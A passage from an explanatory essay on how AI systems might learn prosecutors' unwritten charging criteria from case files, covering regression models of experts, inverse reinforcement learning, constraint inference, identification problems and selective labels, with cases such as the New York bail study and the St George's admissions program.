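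A secret policy of never charging shoplifters would effectively repeal the law just as a published one would, and voters would have less chance to object. The informal leniency that Murray documents has often worked this way. Some unwritten habits have the advantage of letting a line prosecutor make exceptions, but prosecutors in Southern County treated several of their unwritten norms as binding.

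The laws may also encourage secrecy. Anyone who wants to remove a Texas prosecutor has to show that a policy exists, and a published memo is excellent proof. If newcomers instead learn from colleagues that the office doesn't charge first-time shoplifters, there may be no proof. Georgia's law covers a policy announced in a speech, but it is harder to apply to an unstated habit. A cautious chief prosecutor in either state therefore has a reason to leave lenient criteria unwritten, and an AI developer who asks her office for them may get an incomplete answer.

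### Which criteria reached the page?

The English policy mainly recorded criteria that were already in use but unwritten. When the Director decided the James case, he was already taking into account that the family had tried to dissuade James and gained nothing, and he could state both factors once he had to. But the first written version did not express his successor's view about professional carers, which emerged only through a test case four years later.

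Codification works less well when an office conceals its criteria. A court can order a prosecutor to publish a list, as it did in *Purdy*, but readers can't tell from the list alone whether the prosecutor has left something out. They would have to compare the published factors with the decisions. The Texas and Georgia laws could make the problem worse by giving offices a reason to hide criteria that they had merely not written down.

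How prosecutors weigh the factors in the English policy remains at least partly unwritten. Specialist prosecutors may share a sense of when payment matters more than compassion, but the policy does not state it. An AI system given the 22 factors, or any other list of written principles, would have to get the weights from somewhere else.

Points systems supply weights, but not necessarily the ones prosecutors were already using. PROMIS, for example, took its weights from a scale built for another purpose. Where prosecutors had no shared criterion, a system like Polaris could reduce the noise only by creating one, so someone had to decide how many points a theft was worth.

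## How could a machine learn the criteria from past decisions?

Past decisions are the obvious place to look for the weights that the English policy on assisted suicide leaves out, because every prosecutor who closed a case had to weigh the facts, even if she could not have explained how.

### From case files to a formula

The simplest form of imitation learning uses the same kind of regression that Dhami used to study magistrates, but developers apply the equation to new cases instead of using it to describe old ones.

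Suppose an office has 5,000 closed shoplifting files. The developers turn each file into a list of numbers, called features and written *x*. One feature might be the value of the goods in dollars, and another might be 1 if the suspect has a record and 0 if she does not. They also turn each outcome into a label, *y*, which is 1 if the prosecutor charged the suspect and 0 if she did anything milder. Then they choose a model, *f*, that takes the features and returns the probability of a charge. Logistic regression is a common choice:

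*f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The weights *b* start as guesses. Suppose *b*₀ is −2, a record adds 3, and every other weight is zero. A first offender then has a *z* of −2, which gives a 12 percent chance of a charge, while someone with a record has a *z* of 1 and a 73 percent chance. The program compares these probabilities with what the prosecutors did. Its penalty for each file is −ln *f*(*x*) if the prosecutor charged and −ln(1 − *f*(*x*)) if she did not. For the first offender, the penalty is 0.13 if the prosecutor diverted the case and 2.13 if she charged it. The program keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the total penalty until the total stops falling. The developers then run the model on files they had kept aside and count how often it matches the recorded decision.

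Larger models, including language models, can read the police report instead of a list of coded facts, but the steps are much the same.

According to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), the method needs 15 or 20 cases per feature, because with fewer cases fitted weights predict no better than equal ones. The 22 factors in the English policy would therefore require 330 to 440 decided cases. Police referred only 209 in 17 years, and very few ended in a prosecution, so nobody could recover the weights this way. An office with thousands of shoplifting files would have enough.

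### Predicting a decision without knowing its criterion

A model can match past decisions without using the criterion behind them. If a clerk adds an enrolment form to every file going to diversion, a model that uses the form will match the old files almost perfectly but be useless for a new file, which has no form yet. Developers can prevent this by using only facts that the prosecutor had when she decided. This would not have helped with Dhami's magistrates, whose decisions followed what the police and prosecution had already done, so a model of those decisions would mostly show whom the magistrates trusted.

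A model can also use the right facts but weigh them wrongly. Suppose one office weighs a suspect's record twice as heavily as the value of the goods, and another office does the reverse. If the two facts are unrelated and on the same scale, Dawes's arithmetic shows that the two offices' scores will correlate at 0.80. Despite this high correlation, if the scores follow a bell curve and each office charges the top half of its cases, the two will make opposite decisions in about one case in five. A developer could build the second office's rule, see how well it tracked the first office's scores, and wrongly conclude that she had found the first office's criterion.

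She could check by changing one fact in a file, such as whether the guard was hurt, and asking both the model and the prosecutors to decide again. If they respond alike to many such changes, the model is probably using something close to the prosecutors' criterion. Matching the decisions in old files is weaker evidence, because the facts in those files tend to occur together.

### How a copy can be better than the original

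A model of an expert can outperform her, even though it learns only from her decisions, because it leaves out her inconsistency.

Suppose each prosecutor gives every file a score for how strongly it calls for a charge. Her score *S* is the sum of *T*, which comes from a rule the whole office shares, and *E*, an error of her own. The errors are unrelated to the rule and to each other, and *E* has the same variance as *T*. If that variance is 1, each prosecutor's scores have a variance of 2. The correlation between two prosecutors is the variance they share divided by the total:

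1 / 2 = 0.50

The correlation between the shared rule and either prosecutor is

1 / (√1 × √2) = 0.71

A machine that applied the shared rule would therefore agree with each prosecutor more closely than the prosecutors agree with each other. Regression can approximate the rule because errors unrelated to the facts tend to cancel out over many files. Dawes (1972) notes in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that such errors shrink all the regression weights by the same proportion on average, so the weights keep their relative sizes.

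The same example shows how to read an accuracy figure. If scores follow a bell curve and every prosecutor charges the top half of her files, two prosecutors will make the same decision 67 percent of the time, and the shared rule will match each of them 75 percent of the time. A model that learned the shared rule perfectly would therefore score only 75 percent. Natapoff found that many offices charge over 95 percent of misdemeanours. In those offices, a worthless program that always recommended a charge would score over 95 percent.

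The benefit depends on whose files the developers use. A model of one prosecutor removes her day-to-day inconsistency but keeps her personal policies, such as the Southern County newcomer's rule about school buses. A model of the whole office averages all the prosecutors' policies. Neither model removes errors that everyone in the office shares, because those errors are part of *T*.

### Goldberg's psychologists

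Researchers call the technique judgmental bootstrapping. Armstrong (2001) describes it in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* as inferring an expert's rules by regressing her forecasts on the information she used, and mentions three studies in which it improved companies' production decisions.

The classic test is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), which used Paul Meehl's data on 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic the profile looked. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then compared the psychologist's ratings and the model's with the diagnoses.

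| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Average psychologist | 0.28 |
| Average model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Model of the pooled ratings | 0.33 |
| Pooled ratings of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Best weights, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The models beat the psychologists they were modeled on in 86 percent of cases. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the figure was still 72 percent.

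The average gain was small, and the lens model equation shows why. The equation works for one expert if the true diagnosis replaces the second person. The average psychologist's policy correlated at 0.68 with the best policy, which correlated at 0.46 with the diagnoses. If she had applied her policy perfectly, she would have scored 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31, which is the model's score. Her actual ratings correlated at only 0.77 with her policy, which cut her score to 0.24, but she gained back about 0.05 from valid judgments that the model could not express. So the psychologists knew something that the models missed, but they gained less from it than they lost through inconsistency.

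Modelling did not improve the pooled ratings, because averaging 29 people had already removed most of the noise. In the prosecutors' example, the average score of *n* prosecutors correlates with the shared rule at √(*n* / (*n* + 1)), which is 0.89 for four prosecutors. An office that had four people score each file separately would get much of the benefit without a machine, though scoring would take four times as much staff time. Southern County's roundtables probably helped less, since people who discuss a case before deciding do not make independent errors.

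### Dawes changes his mind

In 1971 Dawes published a similar test on admissions to the University of Oregon's graduate psychology programme. Faculty rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967 on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes then checked how well different methods would have predicted those ratings from three facts known at admission: the student's test score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of their previous college.

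The admissions committee's ratings correlated with the later faculty ratings at 0.19, and a model of the committee did so at 0.25. Weights fitted to the faculty ratings reached 0.38 on new cases. The difference between the committee and its model means little by itself, because changes to the committee's rating scale left only 23 students for the comparison, and a correlation based on 23 people can easily be off by 0.2. All the correlations are probably too low, since nobody could rate the applicants whom the committee had rejected.

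Dawes first explained the model's advantage much as Goldberg did. He thought the committee applied valid principles poorly and the model extracted those principles. A year later he wrote, "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to build 10,000 models with random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against the student. These models averaged 0.39, well above the model of the committee, and giving the three facts equal weight produced 0.48. Equal weights also beat the models of experts in Goldberg's data and in the three other data sets Dawes examined.

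Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, later found the same thing with 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. Combining the seven ratings using random positive weights, the same for every candidate, predicted job performance better than the psychologists' overall ratings did. The psychologists still contributed a good deal, because they had produced the seven ratings.

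Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. If that is true of prosecutors, the English policy already contains the most valuable part of their expertise, which is the list of factors and which side each one favours. Anyone could turn that list into a working rule by counting the factors on each side.

The policy tells prosecutors not to do that, and there is a good reason not to apply Dawes's result here. The researchers in all these studies were predicting a later fact, and equal weights did well because many sets of weights predict it about equally well. No later fact shows whether prosecuting a compassionate husband was in the public interest. The dispute is over how much compassion should count, and in the two imaginary offices above, different weights change the outcome for one defendant in five.

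### A test of private information in New York

A prosecutor could object that she knows things that never reach the file. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues tested a similar claim about judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using records of about 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decide soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes home until trial. State law required them to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. They had the file, and also saw the defendant and heard the lawyers.

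The study's best-known model predicted which defendants would miss court. In simulations, using it to choose whom to release reduced missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people.

Another model is more relevant to imitation because it predicted the judges' own decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues used it to rank defendants by how likely a judge was to release them, given the file. They then compared releasing defendants in that order with the judges' actual decisions, keeping the share released the same. If the judges had learned something useful in the courtroom, their actual decisions should have led to fewer missed court dates than the ranking, but they led to more. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that whatever led judges to depart from their usual pattern, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, added noise rather than useful information. Mullainathan,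 a co-author, has since described the same judge treating similar cases differently from day to day as a general failing of criminal justice.

The comparison is hard because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. In *Artificial Intelligence in Public Prosecution*, a set of guidelines for the Americas, Pizarro Zúñiga (2026) calls this the selective labels problem. If judges released only the most reassuring defendants with long records, the good behaviour of those released would make defendants with long records look safer as a group than they are. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by using large differences in leniency between judges with similar caseloads.

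The result is an average, so some judges may well have used private information skilfully. It also concerns a single goal, so a judge who released a risky defendant because he had a small child at home would have done worse without having mispredicted anything. For prosecutors, a similar test could work only for "Can I prove the case?", and only among the cases they charge. On "Should I prove the case?", a prosecutor who departs from her usual pattern after a call from the store manager might have a good reason or a bad one. Only asking her, or having colleagues hear the same call, would help to show which.

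### Inferring goals instead of copying decisions

A model that copies past decisions goes out of date when circumstances change. Southern County's prosecutors dismissed their weakest and least serious cases because the county had too few courtrooms. If the county built more, a model trained on the old files would keep recommending dismissals. A system that had inferred what the prosecutors were trying to achieve could recommend more trials.

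*Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inferring the goals behind someone's behaviour by observing it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in 2000, according to Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It starts from a set of situations *s*, the actions *a* available in each, and the chance that each action leads to each later situation. A policy π is a way of choosing actions. The task is to find a reward function *R*, which gives every action in every situation a value, such that the expert's policy π* earns at least as much as any other policy:

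E[Σ γᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | π*] ≥ E[Σ γᵗ*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) | π] for every π

E stands for the expected value, the sum runs over the steps *t* of a case, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Many reward functions satisfy this condition. Scobee and Sastry point out that a reward of zero for everything does, because every policy is then equally good. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a common remedy in 2008, which is to assume that experts are imperfect and that the probability that they take a given path through a case is proportional to e^*R*, where *R* is the path's total reward. Better paths are then more likely but not certain, and the developers can look for the rewards that make the recorded paths most probable.

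This method adds nothing to imitation learning when a case consists of a single charging decision with no later steps. The probability of a charge is then e^*R*(charge) divided by the sum of e^*R*(charge) and e^*R*(no charge), which is the logistic formula from the shoplifting example, with *z* equal to the difference between the two rewards. The method can do more only if the files record a whole sequence of choices and developers know what each choice was likely to lead to.

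For a system to learn a prosecutor's criteria, her files would need to show each step in order, from screening through plea offers to dismissal or trial, and the options open at each step. They would also need to show what she expected to happen. If she charges first offenders because she wrongly believes that a conviction deters them, a system that assumes she knows the true effects may infer that she values convictions for their own sake.

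### Learning what prosecutors never do

Many of the norms that Frederick and Stemen collected were prohibitions. In Southern County, for example, prosecutors could not defer prosecution for anyone charged with possessing a gun. Constraint inference learns such prohibitions from behaviour. Scobee and Sastry assume that developers already know roughly what people are trying to achieve, and look for the prohibitions that best explain why those people behaved differently from what that goal predicts.

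The probability of the recorded cases, *D*, given a set of constraints, *C*, is

*P*(*D* | *C*) = ∏ e^*R*(ξ) / *Z*(*C*)^*N*

Here ξ is the path a case took, *N* is the number of cases, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of e^*R* over all the paths that the constraints allow. If any recorded case breaks a constraint, the probability is zero. Otherwise, the best constraint removes the paths people would most often have taken without it, since that makes *Z*(*C*) as small as possible.

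Suppose a model predicts that 30 percent of gun possession cases will end in deferred prosecution, because prosecutors generally want to close minor cases with little effort. The office has had 40 such cases, and none ended that way. If no rule prevented deferral, the chance of this would be 0.7⁴⁰, or about one in 1.6 million, so a rule against deferral is a far better explanation. If the model had predicted deferral in only 1 percent of cases, finding none in 40 would be unsurprising and would hardly support a rule. The method can therefore detect a prohibition only if people would otherwise have done the prohibited thing fairly often.

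*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the search for several constraints, which starts with none and repeatedly adds whichever one most raises the probability of the recorded cases.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. They first learned people's usual goals from walks across the empty space, then used later walks to infer where the obstacle was. An office could similarly compare files from before and after a new unit manager arrived.

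The formula gives zero probability to any decision that breaks a constraint, which is a serious problem for prosecutors' files. If one prosecutor once deferred a gun case, by mistake or for a very good reason, the method has to reject the constraint against doing so or replace it with a narrower one. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and hope to relax the requirement. The method also does not distinguish between what people are forbidden to do and what they are unable to do. In their own example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never accelerates beyond a certain rate because of its engine. Similarly, if an office never diverts people with drug addictions, it may disapprove of doing so, or the local programme may have no places.

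Later work removes some of the other simplifications. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, allow for actions with uncertain results and estimate how much risk the expert tolerates. This suits prosecutors who cannot be sure what a jury will do. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* handles continuous quantities by dividing them into cells. If developers put all thefts between $50 and $150 in one cell, the method would miss a rule against charging thefts under $100.

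| Method | What it tries to recover | What the files must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | A rule that reproduces the decisions | The facts known at the time and the outcome, including cases that ended without a charge |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Goals that would explain the decisions | Every step in order, the options at each step, and their likely consequences |
| Constraint inference | Options that prosecutors rule out | The options that were open, a goal known in advance, and enough cases in which the forbidden option was attractive |

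Most offices could supply the data that the method in the first row needs for charged cases. The other two methods need a record of the options a prosecutor considered and rejected, and hardly any offices keep one.

### Systems built on prosecutors' files

The Buenos Aires city public prosecutor's office began developing a system called Prometea in 2017. It drafts legal opinions for a deputy attorney general to review and sign, many of them in disputes over housing assistance. A staff member enters a case number, and the program retrieves the earlier rulings, matches the case to similar ones and fills in the kind of opinion the office gave in those. A 2020 study by Elsa Estevez and colleagues for the Inter-American Development Bank reports that the office went from handling about 130 cases a month to 490.

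Prometea's developers reported a success rate of 96 percent. A figure like this measures how often the program agreed with the office's past practice. It does not show that the office had been treating people in need of housing correctly. The task was also easier than charging, because the developers chose repetitive cases in which the office already had a settled answer. Even if nobody had written the criterion down, a supervisor could probably have stated it.

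A Chinese system comes closer to making charging decisions. The South China Morning Post reported in 2021 that researchers working with the prosecutors' office in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, had trained a program on more than 17,000 cases to identify eight common crimes from a written description. They reported accuracy of over 97 percent. One of the eight was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a vague offence that critics say the authorities use against dissidents. For that offence, high accuracy means that the program applies the charge the way prosecutors have applied it.

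The 97 percent agreement also suggests that the program was labeling the conduct rather than deciding whether it deserved prosecution. If prosecutors in Pudong disagreed about severity as much as the Americans who read about the man at the train station, no program could match their individual decisions so often. A program trained only on cases that prosecutors had charged could not learn when to decline a case.

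Other offices have avoided predicting decisions. Chile's Fiscal HeredIA, which Pizarro Zúñiga describes, extracts names, telephone numbers and bank accounts from large collections of documents and links them for investigators. Under the same guidelines, a model that uses historical data to recommend whether to charge or dismiss is high risk, and it may support a prosecutor's charging decision but never replace it.

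### Getting more from the experts

Developers can use both files and interviews. Interviewers can ask about the files that a model gets wrong, as they can about the shared departures from a regression. This eases the problem that Collins calls mismatched salience.

A newer method has a machine propose the criteria in words. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2025), Arduin Findeis and colleagues start with pairs of texts where people preferred one to the other. A language model suggests principles that might explain each choice, and the program merges similar ones and keeps those that best help a language model reproduce the choices. The researchers used chatbot answers, but an office could try this with pairs of shoplifting files, one charged and one diverted. A supervisor could read the resulting list and strike out anything she would not defend, which she can't do with a table of weights from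 a large model. The danger, which Nisbett and Wilson found in people, is that a plausible reason may have had nothing to do with the decision. Testing whether each principle helps reproduce the choices reduces this danger but does not remove it, because a principle can predict a decision without having caused it.

Dawes describes a case in which researchers got more from experts by asking them narrower questions. In 1974 Denver's police wanted to change to a hollow-point bullet, and opponents called it inhumane. Both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for or against particular bullets. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the answers came down to stopping an attacker, limiting serious injury and sparing bystanders. They then asked the ballistics experts only to rate each bullet on those three points. The policymakers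 could not agree on how much weight to give each point, so the researchers weighted them equally, and the city council accepted the bullet that scored best.

An office could divide its shoplifting decisions in the same way. The elected district attorney would choose which factors count, such as harm to the store and the chance of another theft, and set their weights. Line prosecutors would read each file and rate it on those factors, using whatever tacit skill they have, and a formula would combine the ratings. The district attorney would then use the old files mainly to see how far her weights depart from her office's past decisions. Denver's choice was easier in one respect, because all but eight of the bullets were clearly worse than some other bullet, and any set of weights would have picked one of those eight.

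## Why can past decisions teach the wrong criteria?

A decision depends on what a person wants and on how she goes about getting it. A prosecutor who diverts nearly all first-time shoplifters may think a conviction would do them more harm than good. Or she may want to punish them as severely as she can, and wrongly believe that diversion's classes and fees are harsher than a conviction. Or she may have no view about shoplifters and do what her unit manager did last time. Her files would look the same whichever reason she had.

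Economists call this an identification problem. The data fit several explanations equally well, and collecting more of the same data does not show which one is right. An office that only wants to reproduce old decisions can ignore the problem as long as circumstances stay the same. But if somebody shows that a conviction is harsher than the classes, only the second prosecutor will start charging shoplifters.

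### A goal and its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in its most general form. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents her goals, and a planner *p*, which covers everything that turns goals into behaviour, including her skill, biases and false beliefs. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she does in every situation:

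*p*(*R*) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and wants to know the reward function R. This is like learning that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first. Any reward function will fit, because there is always some planner that would produce π from it.

Some of the explanations that fit are absurd. In one, the person has no goals, and her planner produces π whatever goals it receives. In another, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, so she is perfectly rational and even her mistakes count as things she wanted.

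The most troubling explanation reverses both parts. Let −*p* be a planner that takes a set of goals and does what *p* would do with the opposite goals, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If the planner −*p* receives the goals −*R*, the two reversals cancel:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

A prosecutor who wants to be fair to first offenders, and is fairly good at it, makes the same decisions as one who wants to be unfair but always chooses the action that defeats that goal. If an AI system inferred the second goal from those decisions and pursued it competently, it would deliberately treat first offenders unfairly.

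Scientists normally choose the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the goals and the planner. The reversed explanation needs the same program as the sensible one plus two minus signs, so it is almost as short. The two absurd explanations are probably shorter than the sensible one, because they contain little beyond a list of what the person does. The sensible explanation also has to specify which of her decisions were mistakes and how large each mistake was. Human biases involve many such details. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

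Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this with examples. They prove the result about reversal, but the proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The reversal result alone shows that simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite.

People work out each other's goals all the time and usually agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. A modest one would be that prosecutors usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the reversed explanation. An office could also ask its prosecutors what they were trying to do, but to use the answers it would have to assume that they are honest and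 understand their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers show that people can be honest about their reasons and still be wrong.

Evidence about how someone decided can help too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call his bet or fold. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. Calling fits both goals, even though they are opposites in this hand. If Alice judges by the cards, she expects to win, so she calls to take his money. If she judges by Bob's confidence, she expects to lose, so she calls to flatter him. An observer who knew which evidence she had used could tell what she wanted. That is another reason to have prosecutors think aloud while they read a file.

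### How far more evidence helps

A learner is more likely to confuse two similar goals than a goal and its opposite. In an invented example, 90 percent of diverted shoplifters stay out of trouble, compared with 80 percent of those who are charged. One prosecutor cares only about whether people stay out of trouble and gives 10 points for each person who does, so diversion is worth 9 points to her on average and a charge is worth 8. Another prosecutor thinks diversion is the decent thing to do, so he gives it 1 point and a charge 0, whatever happens later. Diversion leads by 1 point for both, so the logistic formula predicts that each will choose it 73 percent of the time.

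Then the diversion programme loses its best staff and its success rate falls to 70 percent. Diversion is now a point worse than charging for the first prosecutor, and she chooses it only 27 percent of the time. The second prosecutor still chooses it 73 percent of the time. A system that had inferred the wrong goal would have matched every old file but would now give bad advice.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists deal with this problem. Any record of behaviour fits many reward functions, which make different predictions once actions have different consequences. But the survey cites a proof by Cao and colleagues that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments can narrow these to a single reward function, apart from an added constant. Files from before and after the programme's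 decline would distinguish the two prosecutors above, but only if their goals stayed the same and they knew the programme had become worse.

If we assume we know what people want, we can also infer what they believe from their decisions. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players. We can safely assume that the players want to win, so the direction of their serves shows what they believe about their chances. Similarly, if an office assumes that its prosecutors want convictions when they screen cases, it can infer from their decisions what they believe about local juries.

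All these methods assume something about how people choose, and the assumptions are never quite right. For example, the standard methods assume that people value later results less by a fixed proportion at each step, but psychologists have found that people often discount the future differently. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate, or in the assumed consequences of each action, can produce an inferred goal that has almost nothing in common with the true one.

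The proofs concern the worst case, so they show only that past decisions can teach the wrong criteria. *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, tested the problem in simulations. According to Skalse and Abate, wrong assumptions did cause large errors there, but the errors shrank as the assumptions improved. Skalse and Abate also found no guarantee that inferred goals will lead to good behaviour in a new environment, even when the assumptions are correct. That result is harder for an office to deal with, because the main reason to infer goals was to cope with new circumstances.

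*Human irrationality* gives an example of how bias can be informative. Two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference, but an overoptimistic person heads for the reward she likes better. Similarly, a careful prosecutor declines two hopeless cases, while an overconfident one takes the case she cares about. Developers can infer her priorities from that choice, provided they know she is overconfident.

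Developers might hope to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), with mixed results. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required an approximate model of planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy far more than learning the biases improved it. Shah and colleagues recommend combining data with what psychologists know about bias. For prosecutors, that knowledge would have to include the pressures on their decisions, which the files often leave out.

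### A shortage mistaken for mercy

Court shortages changed prosecutors' decisions in Southern County, and a simple example shows what happens when the files don't mention them. Suppose an office charges 80 percent of minor thefts when courtrooms are open and 50 percent when they are short. Half of the cases arise in each condition. The files record the theft and the suspect but nothing about the courts, so a model trained on them learns the average:

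0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65

The model predicts a charge in 65 percent of minor thefts, which is 15 points too low when courtrooms are available and 15 points too high when they are scarce. With 5,000 files, random error in the estimate would be less than one percentage point. Using a million files would reduce that random error further but leave the 15-point errors unchanged.

A system that infers goals makes a related mistake. In the logistic formula, the value of charging minus the value of not charging is ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), where *P* is the share of cases charged. This difference is 1.39 when courtrooms are open, but a system given only the average share calculates 0.62. It therefore underestimates by more than half how much prosecutors value charging minor thefts when they have a free choice, because it mistakes the effect of the courtroom shortage for leniency. Skalse and Abate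 warn about this kind of error, which arises here because the system is wrong about what a charge would have led to.

The missing fact can also distort the weight a model gives to facts that are in the files. Suppose half of the thefts happen downtown and half in the suburbs, and the courts are short of resources for 80 percent of the downtown cases but only 20 percent of the suburban ones. Prosecutors treat the two areas identically, but they will still charge 56 percent of downtown thefts and 74 percent of suburban ones. A model that is given the location but not the state of the courts will learn to be lenient downtown. Anyone who reads its weights may wrongly attribute this leniency to another cause, such as sympathy for poorer suspects.

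The remedy is to record court capacity with each decision so that the model can learn both rates. Somebody still has to decide whether the model should use them. A district attorney may be happy for scarce courtrooms to go to serious cases, or she may want the system to recommend what her prosecutors would do with enough courtrooms and let the prosecutors make any compromise. There is also no complete list of what to record. A prosecutor who knew that a guard had moved away, or that a certain judge was on holiday, might never have thought to mention it.

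### Missing outcomes and missing people

Some facts are missing from the record because of the decisions themselves. When a prosecutor declines a case, nobody learns what a jury would have done. This selective labels problem also complicated the New York bail study. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) explains how it makes predictive models harder to evaluate.

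Suppose an office wants a model to answer "Can I prove the case?" and has 100 old files, each involving a reluctant witness. The prosecutor met every witness and charged the 20 cases in which the witness seemed likely to testify. She won 18 of them. She declined the other 80, of which she would have won 24. The files don't record her impressions, so they show a 90 percent conviction rate for cases with reluctant witnesses. If the office had charged all 100, the rate would have been 42 percent. A model trained on the known outcomes would recommend charging nearly all such cases, because those outcomes come only from the cases she had selected as stronger.

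Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy uses the differences between decision-makers. Suppose two prosecutors are each randomly assigned 100 similar files, and the first charges 80 while the second charges 50. The office takes the first prosecutor's 80 charged cases and removes the 30 that the model ranks weakest. It then compares the convictions in the remaining 50 with those in the second prosecutor's 50. The outcomes of all these cases are known, so the comparison is a fair test of whether the model selects cases better than the second prosecutor does.

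The comparison gives no information about the 20 cases that even the first prosecutor declined. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, proposes to fill such gaps by assuming that experts are right when they consistently agree. That assumption is reasonable for a theft with no witness and no video, but it is dangerous for other kinds of cases, because prosecutors in some places once consistently declined to prosecute lynchings and domestic violence. For the question "Should I prove the case?", the outcome is missing even when the prosecutor charges, because a conviction doesn't show that the case deserved one.

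Other cases never reach the prosecutor, because the police choose what to investigate and refer. Many Northern County prosecutors told Frederick and Stemen that the largest local police department had begun to put less emphasis on undercover investigations and on offences that officers discover themselves. The drug team then saw far fewer large cases and more small ones. A model trained on the earlier files would have learned mostly from one kind of defendant and then been applied to another.

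Police choices also affect facts that look neutral. Suppose two people each steal ten times. Police refer one theft in five on the first person's street and one in twenty on the second's, so the first can expect two referrals and the second will probably have one or none. A model that diverts first offenders may copy the office's criterion perfectly and still treat the two differently, because "first offender" partly means someone whom the police haven't referred before. Prosecutors who apply the criterion by hand have the same problem. An office can't detect it from its own files, so it would need outside evidence, such as stores' records of thefts or surveys of victims.

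### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1980s, a program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London copied a criterion that the school would never have written down. The school had about 150 places a year and roughly twelve applicants for each. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, staff rejected three-quarters of the applicants on their written applications alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, studied how he and his colleagues chose and wrote a program to do the same, hoping to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors.

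Franglen kept adjusting the program until it matched the panel. In 1979 the school tested it by having the computer and the assessors both grade the applicants, and the two agreed 90 to 95 percent of the time. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial screening.

The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, and could take 15 points off the score of someone with a non-European name. Women lost three points on average. Some staff noticed these rules in an internal review, but Franglen assured them that they came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the law against racial discrimination. The commission found the school guilty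 of race and sex discrimination.

Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson report in a 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial (reproduced in the AI Incident Database as *A Blot on the Profession*) that as many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. They stress that the program added no new bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system".

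A high rate of agreement with the panel was no safeguard against discrimination. Sixty applicants are 3 percent of 2,000, so if the program agreed with the panel 95 percent of the time, removing the penalties could have lowered that rate to 92 percent at worst, still within the range that satisfied the school. The agreement rate alone could hardly distinguish a program that discriminated from one that did not. If anything, the discriminatory program would have scored higher, because the test counted every copied act of discrimination as a success.

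The school might have called its treatment of names a concealed criterion or denied that it existed. Some assessors may have known that they marked such applicants down, while others may have believed that they were judging only the application. The program copied both groups' decisions alike. Consistency is the main benefit of copying experts without their noise, but here it made things worse in one respect. An applicant with a foreign name might once have reached an assessor who didn't care about it, but the program applied the same rule to everyone.

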